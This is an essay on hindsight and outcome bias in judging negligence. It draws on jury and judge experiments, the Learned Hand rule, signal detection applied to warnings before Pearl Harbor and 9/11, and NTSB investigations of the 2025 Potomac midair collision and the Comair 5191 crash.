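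An older experiment, reported in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999), did have such a group. People eligible for jury service watched a video about a railway and a stretch of track that had been declared hazardous. Some judged whether the railway should obey an order to stop running trains on it. Others learned that an accident had happened, and judged whether the railway was liable for punitive damages. Almost every measure differed dramatically between foresight and hindsight, but none differed according to whether the accident had caused $240,000 or $24 million of damage. So an accident can change people's judgments a great deal even when its size has no effect. This makes the hindsight explanation of Lea's flat ratings more plausible, though it doesn't show that the explanation is right.

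The participants' views on what to investigate may matter more in practice than their views on blame. Every version contained the same mistakes, so a hospital could have learned the same things from each. If hospitals mostly investigate incidents in which somebody dies, their records will mostly describe errors that led to deaths, and readers will find it hard to tell how often the same errors did no harm.

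### The drawbridge at Duluth

Of these experiments, only the railway one put people in the position of somebody deciding whether to pay for a precaution. Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) also did this and specified what the precaution would cost, which makes it the closest test of how people come to conclude that a known precaution was ignored.

The experiment was based on a real accident, which Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* describes. One night in January 1959, ice on the Buffalo River tore a freighter from its moorings. The freighter pulled a second ship loose, and both hit a drawbridge that the operators had not raised in time. Ice piled up behind the wreckage, and the river flooded for miles. The experiment is set in Duluth, on an invented river, and the question is whether to employ a bridge operator at all during the winter, when the river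 normally freezes and no ships pass.

Seventy-six Stanford students each watched a slide show with a half-hour recording. In the foresight condition, a planning committee was deciding whether to hire a bridge operator. In the hindsight condition, a court was hearing a claim against the city, which had decided not to hire one. A sudden thaw had sent a loose barge and blocks of ice under the lowered bridge, and the river had backed up and flooded a bakery. A third group also heard the trial, with added warnings about hindsight.

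Everyone heard practically the same evidence from the same six witnesses. The river had reached dangerous levels 14 times, in five of the past 60 years, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. An engineer from the city's disaster commission presented a memo in which the commission warned that ice or debris could jam under the bridge and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The commission's chairman called the engineer overzealous. A dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector recalled four or five in forty years but couldn't remember the specific occasions. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage.

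After a disaster, people tend to focus on a memo like the commission's. In this study, the foresight group was also given the memo, along with the reasons to doubt it.

#### The Learned Hand rule

The students had to apply a rule that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, someone who skipped the precaution was negligent if

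B < P × L.

People ought to take a precaution when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Courts must judge the probability of that harm by what the defendant knew, or should have known, at the time.

The operator's wages (B) are $100,000 and a flood would cause $1 million of damage (L), so the city was negligent if the yearly chance of a preventable flood (P) was above 10%. A student who puts P at 5% expects $50,000 of damage a year, which is less than the wages, so by that estimate the city was right to save the money. At 15%, the expected damage is $150,000 and the city was negligent. The most common answers were 5%, given by 14 students, and 15%, given by 11.

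The rule deals with the fourth claim in "a known precaution was ignored", that the remedy was worth its cost. It also includes the cost of the general policy, because the city would have had to pay $100,000 every winter, not only in the winter when the barge came down. Someone judging after the bakery has flooded easily compares one year's wages with $1 million, which amounts to setting P at 100%.

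#### What the students decided

In the foresight condition, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. Among those who heard the trial, 29 of 51 (56.9%) found the city liable for not hiring one. Most people who knew about the flood therefore faulted the city for a choice that about three-quarters of people without that knowledge would have made.

These results don't show that hindsight produced all of the findings of negligence, because about a quarter of students wanted an operator before anything had happened. If the two groups were otherwise alike and nobody became more lenient on hearing of the flood, outcome knowledge accounts for 33 of the 57 percentage points, or a bit more than half of the findings. The groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 points.

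The students' probability estimates changed much less than their verdicts. Kamin and Rachlinski give separate averages for those who favoured the operator and those who didn't, which imply an overall average of about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. This multiplies the odds by about 1.5, somewhat less than the doubling that Fischhoff found. It had such a large effect on the verdicts because the estimates were so close to the probability at which the operator was worth the cost. That threshold would have been 1% if the operator had cost $10,000, and 50% at $500,000. In either case, a move from 9% to 13% would have changed hardly anyone's mind.

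Hindsight should therefore distort verdicts most when it was a close call whether a precaution was worth taking. Hindsight bias is a much weaker excuse for skipping a precaution that took little effort or money, such as the wire count that British Rail had already made compulsory before the Clapham crash, or the £100 oil sample for the fictional ferries.

Alternatively, students may have made up their minds first and then picked a probability on the matching side of 10%. Those who favoured the operator or blamed the city gave an average estimate of 16% in foresight and 18% in hindsight, while the rest gave about 7% in both. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that they can't exclude this explanation, though they doubt that it accounts for the result. If it does, the result is closer to outcome bias, because students felt that the city ought to pay for the bakery and chose a probability to match.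 The city loses the case either way, but the remedy would be different, since helping jurors to estimate probabilities is no use if they decide the verdict first.

#### Which group was right?

Foresight judgments can also be wrong, because people may underestimate things that haven't happened yet, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge. The evidence in the case allows a rough check. The river was dangerously high in 5 years out of 60, or about 8%. If a flood needs high water, as it did in the story, 8% is about the highest probability the record supports, and the true figure should be lower because something must also jam under the bridge. This favours the foresight majority, but not decisively, since ice could perhaps dam a river that was not especially high, and 60 years is a short record for a rare event. It would be hard to call the city reckless on these figures. But a sensible person could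 have argued for 11%, so it would be nearly as hard to call the committee member who wanted the operator foolish.

#### The warning

The third group got more help in resisting hindsight bias than most real juries get. At the start, the judge told them to consider how events could have turned out differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had come and that the operator had sat in a booth all winter for nothing. At the end, the judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all.

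Of these 25 students, 14 (56.0%) found the city liable, compared with 15 of 26 (57.7%) without the warning. A modest benefit could go undetected in groups this small, but there is no sign of one. Kamin and Rachlinski think the warning may have failed because the judge only asked students to imagine alternatives and did not make them write any down.

#### Other explanations

The students in the two conditions had slightly different tasks. A committee decides how to spend public money, while a court decides whether a city or a bakery should bear a loss that has already happened, and some people will side with the bakery whatever the odds were. Kamin and Rachlinski answer that all the students were told to decide on the probability alone, and that the hindsight groups gave higher probabilities as well as harsher verdicts. This helps, unless the students chose their verdicts first and then gave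 probabilities to match. The railway experiment has the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because obeying a safety order and paying punitive damages differ more.

The students also decided without deliberating as a jury would, and nobody told them that a plaintiff has to prove the case. That instruction might have changed a few close verdicts in the city's favor. Oddly, students who heard the plain version of the trial rated the city's lawyer higher than the foresight group rated the matching speaker, yet they found against the city more often.

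### Judges and other professionals

Judges have training and practice in setting aside things they know. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case but told only some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm had been more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The difference in perceived foreseeability statistically accounted for the difference in verdicts. The judges were fairly junior, with an average age of 31 and between one and eight years of experience.

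The judges also rated how foreseeable it was that some kind of harm would follow, and the two groups didn't differ significantly, which is relevant to how inquiries should phrase their questions. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the question was too vague, and that judges who knew the outcome thought of that outcome when they answered. But it may also be that hindsight mainly affects how foreseeable the particular accident seems, and that judgments about whether the conduct was dangerous in general are less affected.

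Results for judges are mixed. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which judges ignored what a police search had turned up when deciding whether the police had good grounds for it, and another in which hindsight affected judges less than mock jurors. The paper's own first experiment tested 633 European insolvency professionals, mostly lawyers and practitioners, with some judges. In the scenario, a company in trouble hires a new chief executive, who proposes a risky rescue plan. Half of the participants learned that the company then went bankrupt, its employees lost their jobs, and some of its suppliers collapsed.

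Knowing about the bankruptcy raised participants' estimate of its probability from 48% to 52% (d = 0.20) and lowered their opinion of the plan by 1.4 points on an 11-point scale (d ≈ 0.66). Four percentage points of extra risk can't easily explain so large a drop. The professionals seem to have thought less of the plan even though their estimate of the risk changed little, much as Baron and Hershey's students did with the roulette wheel. They also held the chief executive more responsible, but only by 2.8 to 2.4 on a seven-point scale, so even those who knew about the bankruptcy tended to disagree that the executive was liable.

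The opposite pattern appears in *The detrimental effect of hindsight, culpable causation, and gender biases*, a University of Waikato thesis on criminal trials of parents whose children have carried out shootings. In its first experiment, people who knew about the crime gave higher estimates of its probability, as expected, but their judgments of negligence and culpability did not change. Other experiments in the thesis suggest that jurors were responding to other factors, since they punished a drug dealer who owned a gun more harshly than a hunter for the same carelessness.

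The Duluth students had an explicit rule that tied the verdict to a probability of 10%, so a small shift in their estimates could change their verdicts. The people in the Waikato experiment may have had no such threshold in mind, or their estimates may have stayed on the same side of it. Perhaps they thought that a parent should lock up a gun whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Researchers have to measure both estimates and verdicts, because a biased estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a biased verdict and, as the insolvency experiment shows, a verdict can be biased even when the estimate is nearly unbiased.

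### When nothing goes wrong

The same biases should make risky decisions look sound when they turn out well. This matters for precautions because skipping one usually causes no immediate harm, and someone then has to decide whether to keep skipping it.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń told 169 people about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She paid for flood protection in earlier years, but this year she doesn't expect a flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending, the river stays low and the pickers are pleased with their kitchens. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings, and a worker and his two children drown.

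People who read the dry ending thought that a flood had been less likely. They also thought that Ms Russel had been less negligent and deserved less blame (d = 0.70) and much less punishment (d = 1.18). The flood ending seemed to increase blame by raising people's estimates of how likely a flood had been. They thought she had had better reason to expect one and so ought to have known about the risk, even though they had read that nobody saw the downpour coming. Judgments of probability and negligence explained only about a third of the effect on punishment.

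When Kneer and Skoczeń showed another 84 people both endings side by side, for two farmers who had made the same choice, the differences shrank. About four in five rated the chance of a flood the same for both farmers, to within five points. Most also blamed them equally, though only about half thought they deserved equal punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń infer that people don't really believe luck changes how negligent someone was, but overlook this when they see only one case. An inquiry normally considers only one case, as does a manager reviewing a year in which nothing went wrong.

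The river never came close to flooding in Ms Russel's dry summer, so it was not quite a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used a closer example, a psychiatric case drawn from real investigations into homicides. Doctors discussed the patient's risks in small groups and learned the outcome halfway through. Those who learned that the patient had killed someone went back to the referral letter and picked out passages about danger to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who learned that nothing bad had happened thought far better of the original plan for managing the patient than they had a few minutes earlier. These preliminary results came from only ten doctors, so they illustrate the pattern but can't establish how common it is.

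The hospital incidents with little or no harm are probably the best examples of near misses in these experiments, and the results give some grounds for optimism. Lea's participants thought these incidents were just as avoidable as the fatal ones and rated the importance of investigating them at 4.09 out of 5. However, the participants had an investigator's report to read, whereas in a busy hospital someone would first have to decide that an incident was worth reporting even though the patient came to no harm.

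A flood is much stronger evidence about the yearly risk than a winter without one. Suppose Duluth's planners think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, so their best estimate is 10%, exactly the threshold in Hand's rule. After a winter without a flood, they should lower the estimate to about 9.7%. After a flood, they should raise it to 12.5%. A city that hires an operator after a flood may therefore be acting sensibly, even if it was not negligent before. It would take about ten dry winters in a row to lower the planners' estimate as strongly as a single flood raises it. If they decide after one or two that the engineer with the memo was worrying about nothing, they are reading too much into the outcome, as the jurors did, but in the opposite direction.

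## Why warnings are clearer after the event

In the Duluth experiment, every participant read the engineer's memo, which was the only one of its kind. Real officials receive many memos, most of them about things that never happen. After a disaster, an investigator can pick out the memos that described it and ignore the rest.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The classic study of this problem is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), about Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington had many warnings of danger. Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued that the true signals had reached officials mixed with what she called noise, the many other signals that pointed elsewhere. Her explanation was less sinister than some others offered after the attack, which held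 that commanders in the Pacific had been criminally negligent, or even that the President had plotted the disaster.

According to an essay on History News Network, other warnings concerned the Philippines, the Dutch East Indies and, most often, the Panama Canal. Japan did attack the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, so the warnings about them were not false alarms. They were irrelevant only to predicting an attack on Hawaii, and nobody knew beforehand that Hawaii was the place to watch. Wohlstetter wrote that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant ...", and that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

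Noise may not be the whole explanation. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to the book, blamed a "poverty of expectations". If officials hardly considered an attack on Hawaii, a clearer signal might not have helped them much. They were also fairly sure that Japan would attack somewhere, so they could have put every plausible target on alert without working out which warning was right. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on the attacks of September 2001, quotes a historian who took this harsher view of Pearl Harbor, thinking that the warning had been clear and that "alert measures bowed to routine".

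### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes the problem more exactly. A radar operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft. Reporting a real aircraft is a hit, and overlooking one is a miss. Reporting a flock of birds as an aircraft is a false alarm, a warning that is not followed by the harm it points to. Ignoring the birds is a correct rejection.

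Aircraft tend to make stronger radar blips than birds, but some birds make stronger blips than some aircraft, so the operator has to choose a threshold above which to report. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. Only better information, such as from a sharper radar, can increase hits without increasing false alarms.

An organisation can therefore miss a real hazard because its information was poor or because it set its threshold too high. Poor information is a reasonable excuse if better information was unavailable or too expensive. The organisation also needs to justify its choice of threshold by the costs involved.

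Suppose that the staff of a large company raise 100,000 concerns, and that one in 1,000 precedes a disaster. The company's reviewers are good at their job and flag 90% of the real hazards and only 10% of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged concern is real:

P(real | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0089.

The reviewers flag 90 of the 100 real hazards and 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless concerns. Of the 10,080 concerns they flag, 90 are real hazards, which is about 0.9%, or one in 112.

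The middle row of the table shows this case. The other rows show the results equally perceptive reviewers would get if they used a different threshold, assuming that the apparent seriousness of each kind of concern follows a bell curve and that both curves have the same spread.

| Threshold | Real hazards flagged, of 100 | Harmless concerns flagged, of 99,900 | Chance that a flagged concern is real |
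|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 59 | 999 | 1 in 18 |
| Middle | 90 | 9,990 | 1 in 112 |
| Loose | 99 | 39,960 | 1 in 405 |

Now suppose the company does nothing and all 100 disasters happen. The investigators find that reviewers had flagged the hazard in 90 of the 100 cases, so the chance of finding a warning given a disaster is 90%. But the reviewers had to work with the chance of a disaster given a warning, which was 0.9%. A warning in the file is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, because good reviewers would have flagged the hazard before most disasters.

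Whether the company should have acted depends on how much a disaster costs compared with a precaution. If a precaution costs £1,000 per concern and always works, acting on all 10,080 flagged concerns costs £10.08 million and prevents 90 disasters, which is £112,000 for each one. Acting on them all therefore saves money if a disaster costs more than about 112 times as much as a precaution, or 224 times if the precaution works only half the time. The company was right to leave the concerns alone if a disaster costs £50,000, but it should have acted on them all if a disaster costs £10 million, even though 111 out of every 112 were harmless and nobody could tell which one was not.

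Noise can excuse people for failing to recognise the warning that mattered, but not for failing to act when the potential loss is large and the precaution cheap. If every warning was worth acting on, people did not need to know which one was real.

A threshold can be better than doing nothing without being the best one. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one prevents 31 more disasters and requires 9,022 more precautions, or 291 for each disaster prevented. If a disaster costs 150 times as much as a precaution, acting on all 10,080 flagged concerns is better than doing nothing, but acting only on the 1,058 most serious ones is better than either. A manager who ignored a moderately serious warning for this reason could have been right to do so even if a disaster followed.

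A second warning can greatly raise the chance that a concern is real. If another team, just as perceptive and working from separate evidence, reviews the flagged concerns, it will flag 81 of the 90 real ones and 999 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The chance that a concern flagged by both teams is real is about one in 13. But if the second team has only read the first team's memo, its agreement adds no evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision analysis that revisits Pearl Harbor, treats this as part of an intelligence analyst's problem of deciding whether to raise the alarm or wait for more signals, which may be independent or correlated. After a disaster, a stack of ten memos looks damning, but it is much stronger evidence if the memos drew on ten separate sources than if they all drew on one.

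### The cost of acting on every warning

The best-known version of the argument from noise is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, in *Hindsight Bias*, the 2007 essay that credits the Gurkha study to the wrong paper. Yudkowsky argues that people looking back greatly underestimate what effective precautions cost, because they count only the cost of dealing with the problem that turned out to matter. The real price is the cost of the general policy, which for the ferry company meant rebuilding a gearbox after every alarm. (He applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, where critics dispute how well it fits.)

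Yudkowsky also thinks that people who overlook this cost learn lessons that are too specific. After 11 September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned box-cutters from aeroplanes, as if the mistake had been to neglect that particular precaution. He had expected somebody to dig up minor intelligence warnings about al Qaeda. He was sure they existed, but thought the authorities probably also had minor warnings about Mafia activity, nuclear material for sale and an invasion from Mars.

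A reader objected in the comments that nobody had credible warnings about Mars, and wanted the FBI to do its best to stop the Mafia and loose nuclear material too. The reader suspected Yudkowsky of a "bias-correction bias", assuming that a criticism comes from hindsight bias merely because it could. Yudkowsky replied that following up every warning that seemed equally serious would have been prohibitively expensive, and that in 2001 nobody knew terrorism would become the decade's main worry, rather than, say, a rogue missile launch or a home-made virus. Another commenter said that the officials responsible for preventing terrorism had been worried about something very like the attacks, and was asked in reply which fifty other things those officials had been worried about.

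The general-policy argument depends on how many warnings looked as serious and how much time and money it would have taken to act on each, and Yudkowsky gives neither number. If the warnings differed in credibility, as the objector says, those that looked as serious may be a small share of all the warnings. Acting on one may also require only a phone call or a cheap test, like the oil sample in the ferry example. The argument shows what a critic has to count before calling a precaution obvious, but it doesn't show that the total will be too high.

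### The 9/11 Commission's attempt

Before judging anyone, the 9/11 Commission asked whether insights that seemed apparent afterwards would have been meaningful at the time, given what people could reasonably have known or done. It accepted that the volume of warnings was a serious difficulty. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the commission that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports.

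Several reports from before the September 11 attacks now seem to have predicted them. In August 1998, intelligence agencies received a report about Libyans who wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center, but nobody could corroborate it. A year later, FAA analysts included a "suicide hijacking operation" among their scenarios for al Qaeda but judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers can't bargain for the release of prisoners.

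Hindsight also makes the loss that people could have expected seem larger. Before the September 11 attacks, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. One week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, sent an angry note to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, asking her to imagine the day after a strike. Even he wrote of "hundreds" of dead, and nearly 3,000 people died. Someone weighing precautions in 2001 would have multiplied a small probability by a loss smaller than the one that occurred.

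The commissioners still criticised the government, mainly for not making the warnings easier to recognise. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed methods to guard against surprise attack, which the commissioners summarised in four steps: imagine how an enemy might attack, list signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs, and build defences. They said these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried" against al Qaeda, except for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

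If analysts had thought about aircraft as weapons, the 9/11 commissioners argue, they would soon have noticed that al Qaeda lacked suicide operatives who could fly large jets, and would have added flight training to their list of warning signs. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists taking an interest in aircraft training in Arizona. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and top CIA officials received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Neither event led to a wider warning, because nobody had set up the warning system to look for such signs. In signal detection terms, the commissioners wanted a better way to distinguish signals from noise, which would have picked out these reports without requiring anyone to chase the other hundred thousand.

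Hindsight may be at work here too. The commissioners knew which method of attack to analyse and which constraint the analysis would reveal. A government in 1999 would have had to run the same exercise for trucks, boats, trains and so on, and some of the lists would have been useless. But analysis takes few resources. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had 30 to 40 analysts, and adding about ten in 2001 was considered a major bureaucratic victory. Even twenty such exercises would have required very few resources relative to the threat Clarke described. However, analysts might not have found the pilot problem without already knowing the answer.

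The commissioners also listed defences that a serious study could have suggested, such as hardening cockpit doors, putting air marshals on domestic flights and searching passengers the screening system had already flagged. A strong cockpit door makes any hijacking harder, so airlines could have fitted one without knowing which threat report was true. The cost would still have needed to be justified, and the commissioners do not give the figures for this.

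They also judged that putting two of the hijackers on a watchlist would probably not have prevented the attacks by itself, because neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. Clarke conceded that the attacks would have happened even if the government had adopted all his policy advice at once. Many people who argue publicly about missed opportunities assume that such measures would have prevented the attacks.

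### Which warnings get written down

Most people learn about a disaster from written accounts, whose writers choose which warnings to include. Wikipedia stores every old version of its articles, so researchers could compare articles on many kinds of events from before and after each event. Articles about disasters reliably showed hindsight bias, while most others showed none.

*Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and Cress, 2020) followed this up by comparing Wikipedia's article on a state election with the judgments of people surveyed before and after the result. As its title indicates, Wikipedia showed less bias than the people did. Perhaps the site's rules about reliable sources keep out ordinary bias, but they would help less after a disaster, when reliable sources are themselves full of warnings. Within a week of the accident at the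 Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, newspapers were reporting on leaked diplomatic cables that described a warning to Japan about earthquakes and nuclear safety. People have little reason to look for similar warnings about plants that came through undamaged.

An article can become biased by hindsight even if every sentence in it is true. Editors add accurate, well-sourced paragraphs about a warning that was ignored before a disaster, but they have no reason to add one about the warnings that no disaster followed.

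Readers then pick up the bias. In one experiment, 446 people from six countries, including Japan, Germany and the United States, read the Wikipedia article on the Fukushima plant as it stood either before or after the accident. A second experiment used 144 people from the United States and Vietnam. Those who read the later version judged the disaster more likely, more inevitable and more foreseeable. Other work on biased articles found the same effect even in people who already knew about the event and had developed a hindsight bias. Some of this effect could be learning, because the later article presumably also contains new facts about the plant's weaknesses. But readers can't correct for the warnings the article leaves out.

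Two weeks after an airliner and a helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, Ari Schulman named this kind of selection "disastership bias" in The New Atlantis article *If the Reagan Airport crash was "waiting to happen"*. This bias, the opposite of survivorship bias, means that we mostly hear about predictions of disaster when they come true. Pilots had called the mixing of helicopters and airliners at Reagan Airport "an accident waiting to happen" in 1991 and again in 1993. A prediction with no date is hard to prove wrong, and this one had more than thirty years to come true.

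### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet from Wichita was about to land on runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, a charted helicopter path with a ceiling of 200 feet. The two collided about half a mile from the airport at roughly 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

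The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, published its first findings within six weeks. According to its *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal descent to runway 33. The board called the risk "intolerable". It also counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came close to each other near the airport. FlightGlobal reported the figure and noted that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had faulted the Federal Aviation Administration for failing over years to recognise the danger.

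With 15,214 warnings, it seems incredible that nobody acted. But the number depends on what counts as close. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report, gives counts at three thresholds, out of 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. (The last two groups both fall within the first.)

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Per month | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
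| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 ft | 15,214 | 390 | 1 in 62 flights |
| Under 600 ft | Under 400 ft | 210 | 5.4 | 1 in 4,500 flights |
| Under 1,500 ft | Under 200 ft | 85 | 2.2 | 1 in 11,100 flights |

(The report gives the 85 events as 0.004% of operations, but the division comes to 0.009%.)

At the widest threshold, an alarm would have gone off 13 times a day, which makes it nearly useless as a warning of a collision. A helicopter following the charted river route will often be within a mile of a landing aeroplane. The count also doesn't show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping clear, which was how the airport normally separated them. The 85 closest events are more informative, and at two a month somebody could have investigated each one.

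There is some hindsight in that too, because the analysts chose these limits after the crash. A threshold that already existed would be fairer. In its guidance for pilots, the FAA has long used 500 feet to define a near midair collision. When it searched its radar records after the accident, it found that helicopters on Route 4 and the adjoining Route 1 had come within 500 feet of arriving or departing aeroplanes 5.6 times a month on average since 2018. An alarm set at that distance would have gone off more than once a week on average for years. The FAA had the radar data but had not been using it to count such encounters.

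#### Would the airport have stood out?

It is harder to say whether Reagan National would have looked worse than other airports. The NTSB gives no comparable counts for the rest of the country and says that the lack of a standard measure of "too close" makes such comparisons difficult. But airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously near, and the rate of these orders can be compared. Around Reagan National it was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, which would have been reassuring against a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257, counting from the highest rate.

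However, the system gives no such orders to aircraft descending below 900 feet. Its designers chose that limit to avoid nuisance alarms near the ground, given the technology they had. The limit kept the system from ordering the jet to evade the helicopter and kept encounters on the last part of the approach out of the statistics. In simulations of the accident with a newer system, lowering the limit to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit is feasible, since pilots who get too many false alarms while landing might stop trusting the system.

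Relevant warnings were also hard to pick out from the written reports. Between 2020 and 2024, pilots filed 16,116 voluntary safety reports related to the airport, of which 85 concerned close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters. (The match with the number in the table is a coincidence.) Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports over eleven years, of which 90 concerned such close calls. The airline, the pilots' union and the controllers' union did not have the radar data, and all three told investigators that their reviews of safety reports had not identified a heightened risk of such a collision there. Pilots have every reason to take this risk seriously, so this is decent evidence that the danger was not obvious from the reports alone.

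The FAA had more information. An automated system that searches radar tracks for risky encounters flagged 874 around the airport in the three years to May 2025. That is about 24 a month, not an overwhelming number. FAA reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken the rules.

#### Three circles on a map

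The strongest evidence that the warnings could be told apart from noise before the crash comes from the airport's own controllers. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, at about the same place as the later crash, a group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no record of the proposal or a reply, so this part of the account depends on what people remembered after the crash, and such memories tend to shift to fit the known outcome.

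The evidence for the next proposal is stronger. In 2022 the group asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, and an FAA manager confirmed receiving the request for chart changes in 2023. The aircraft later collided at one of the three. The FAA rejected the hotspots because its charts used that term only for places on the ground.

The people who knew the airspace best had warnings about two other places, not fifty, that they thought were equally serious, and acting on all three would have meant drawing three circles on a map. The circles might not have saved anyone, since the helicopter's crew had been told about the jet and twice reported having it in sight. Closing Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use would have been far more likely to prevent the collision.

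Closing the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened would have cost something, but probably not a great deal. Runway 33 took about 4% of arrivals. In the 13 months up to the accident, 523 helicopter flights used that stretch, and about half of them went above the height limit at some point. Even if every flight had needed a $10,000 detour, the total would have been about $5 million a year. If the collision cost $1 billion in lives and aircraft, and the arrangement would produce one every 40 years, the expected loss is $25 million a year, five times the cost of the detours.

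These figures are rough, and the collision rate is the least certain. Before the accident, the FAA could have pointed out that the route had existed since 1986 without such a collision, but that record offered little reassurance. If the true rate were one collision every 40 years, the chance of going 39 years without one would still be better than one in three. The calculation also leaves out practical drawbacks. Police, the Coast Guard and government evacuation flights used the route, and the NTSB warned that making helicopters wait would add to the controllers' workload.

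The general policy also would not have meant redesigning helicopter routes nationwide. Most of the FAA's helicopter charts gave no altitudes for their routes, and the altitudes that were published were above 1,000 feet, except around Washington and Los Angeles. FAA rules already required an annual review of each chart, but the agency could not produce a record of any review for Washington. A reviewer who compared Route 4 with the approach to runway 33 could have found the 75-foot gap by geometry, without reading any pilots' reports.

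## How accident investigations arrive at causes

Accident investigators know the outcome before they begin. They start with the wreckage and work backwards, so that knowledge can affect each step, and nobody runs a comparison in which people judge the same events without knowing how they ended. Almost everything the public knows about the collision over the Potomac comes from investigators who worked this way.

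People have explained the same facts about the crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, in several ways. Shortly after six in the morning on 27 August 2006, while it was still dark, the tower cleared the pilots to take off from runway 22, which is 7,003 feet long. They lined up instead on runway 26, which crosses it and is 3,501 feet long. The jet needed at least 3,744 feet to take off. As it accelerated, the first officer said it was "weird with no lights", and the captain said "yeah". The jet hit trees beyond the runway, and 49 of the 50 people aboard died.

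The NTSB (2007) decided the probable cause was the pilots' failure to use the available cues to work out where they were and to check that they were on the right runway. It listed two contributing factors: the pilots' conversation about other matters while taxiing, and the FAA's failure to require specific permission for every runway crossing. The board's chairman blamed "poor human performance".

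### Working backwards from the wreckage

An investigator has to choose where the account of an accident starts. At Lexington, it could start with the pilots taxiing out three and a half minutes before take-off, with the building work that had left the airport's signs inconsistent with the pilots' charts, or with the FAA's rules on crossing runways. If it starts with the taxiing, it includes almost no one but the pilots. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2002) argues that no accident has a true beginning, because whatever started it had causes of its own. He therefore asks investigators to state where they begin and explain why.

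An investigator who traces events back from the damage finds several points where somebody could have prevented it. The pilots could have compared their compass heading with the runway number, or stopped when they noticed the missing lights. Viewed in this order, the accident looks like a series of wrong choices.

*A STAMP Analysis of the LEX Comair 5191 Accident* (Nelson, 2008) describes the take-off as an airline pilot would experience it. The remark about the lights came at between 65 and 80 knots. Above 100 knots, pilots abandon a take-off only for an engine failure, a fire or an aircraft that seems unsafe to fly. The crew therefore had a few seconds to work out what the darkness meant. The first officer already had a harmless explanation, because he had seen lights out "all over the place" when he flew in two nights earlier.

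Investigators also have to select evidence, and a theme can guide their selection. In December 1995, an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The official investigators thought the crew had been hurrying and supported this with remarks from the cockpit recording. Dekker objects that the remarks were scattered over more than half an hour and that the investigators grouped them together knowing how the flight had ended. He calls this a tautology because they chose the remarks to fit the theme of haste, then cited them as evidence of it.

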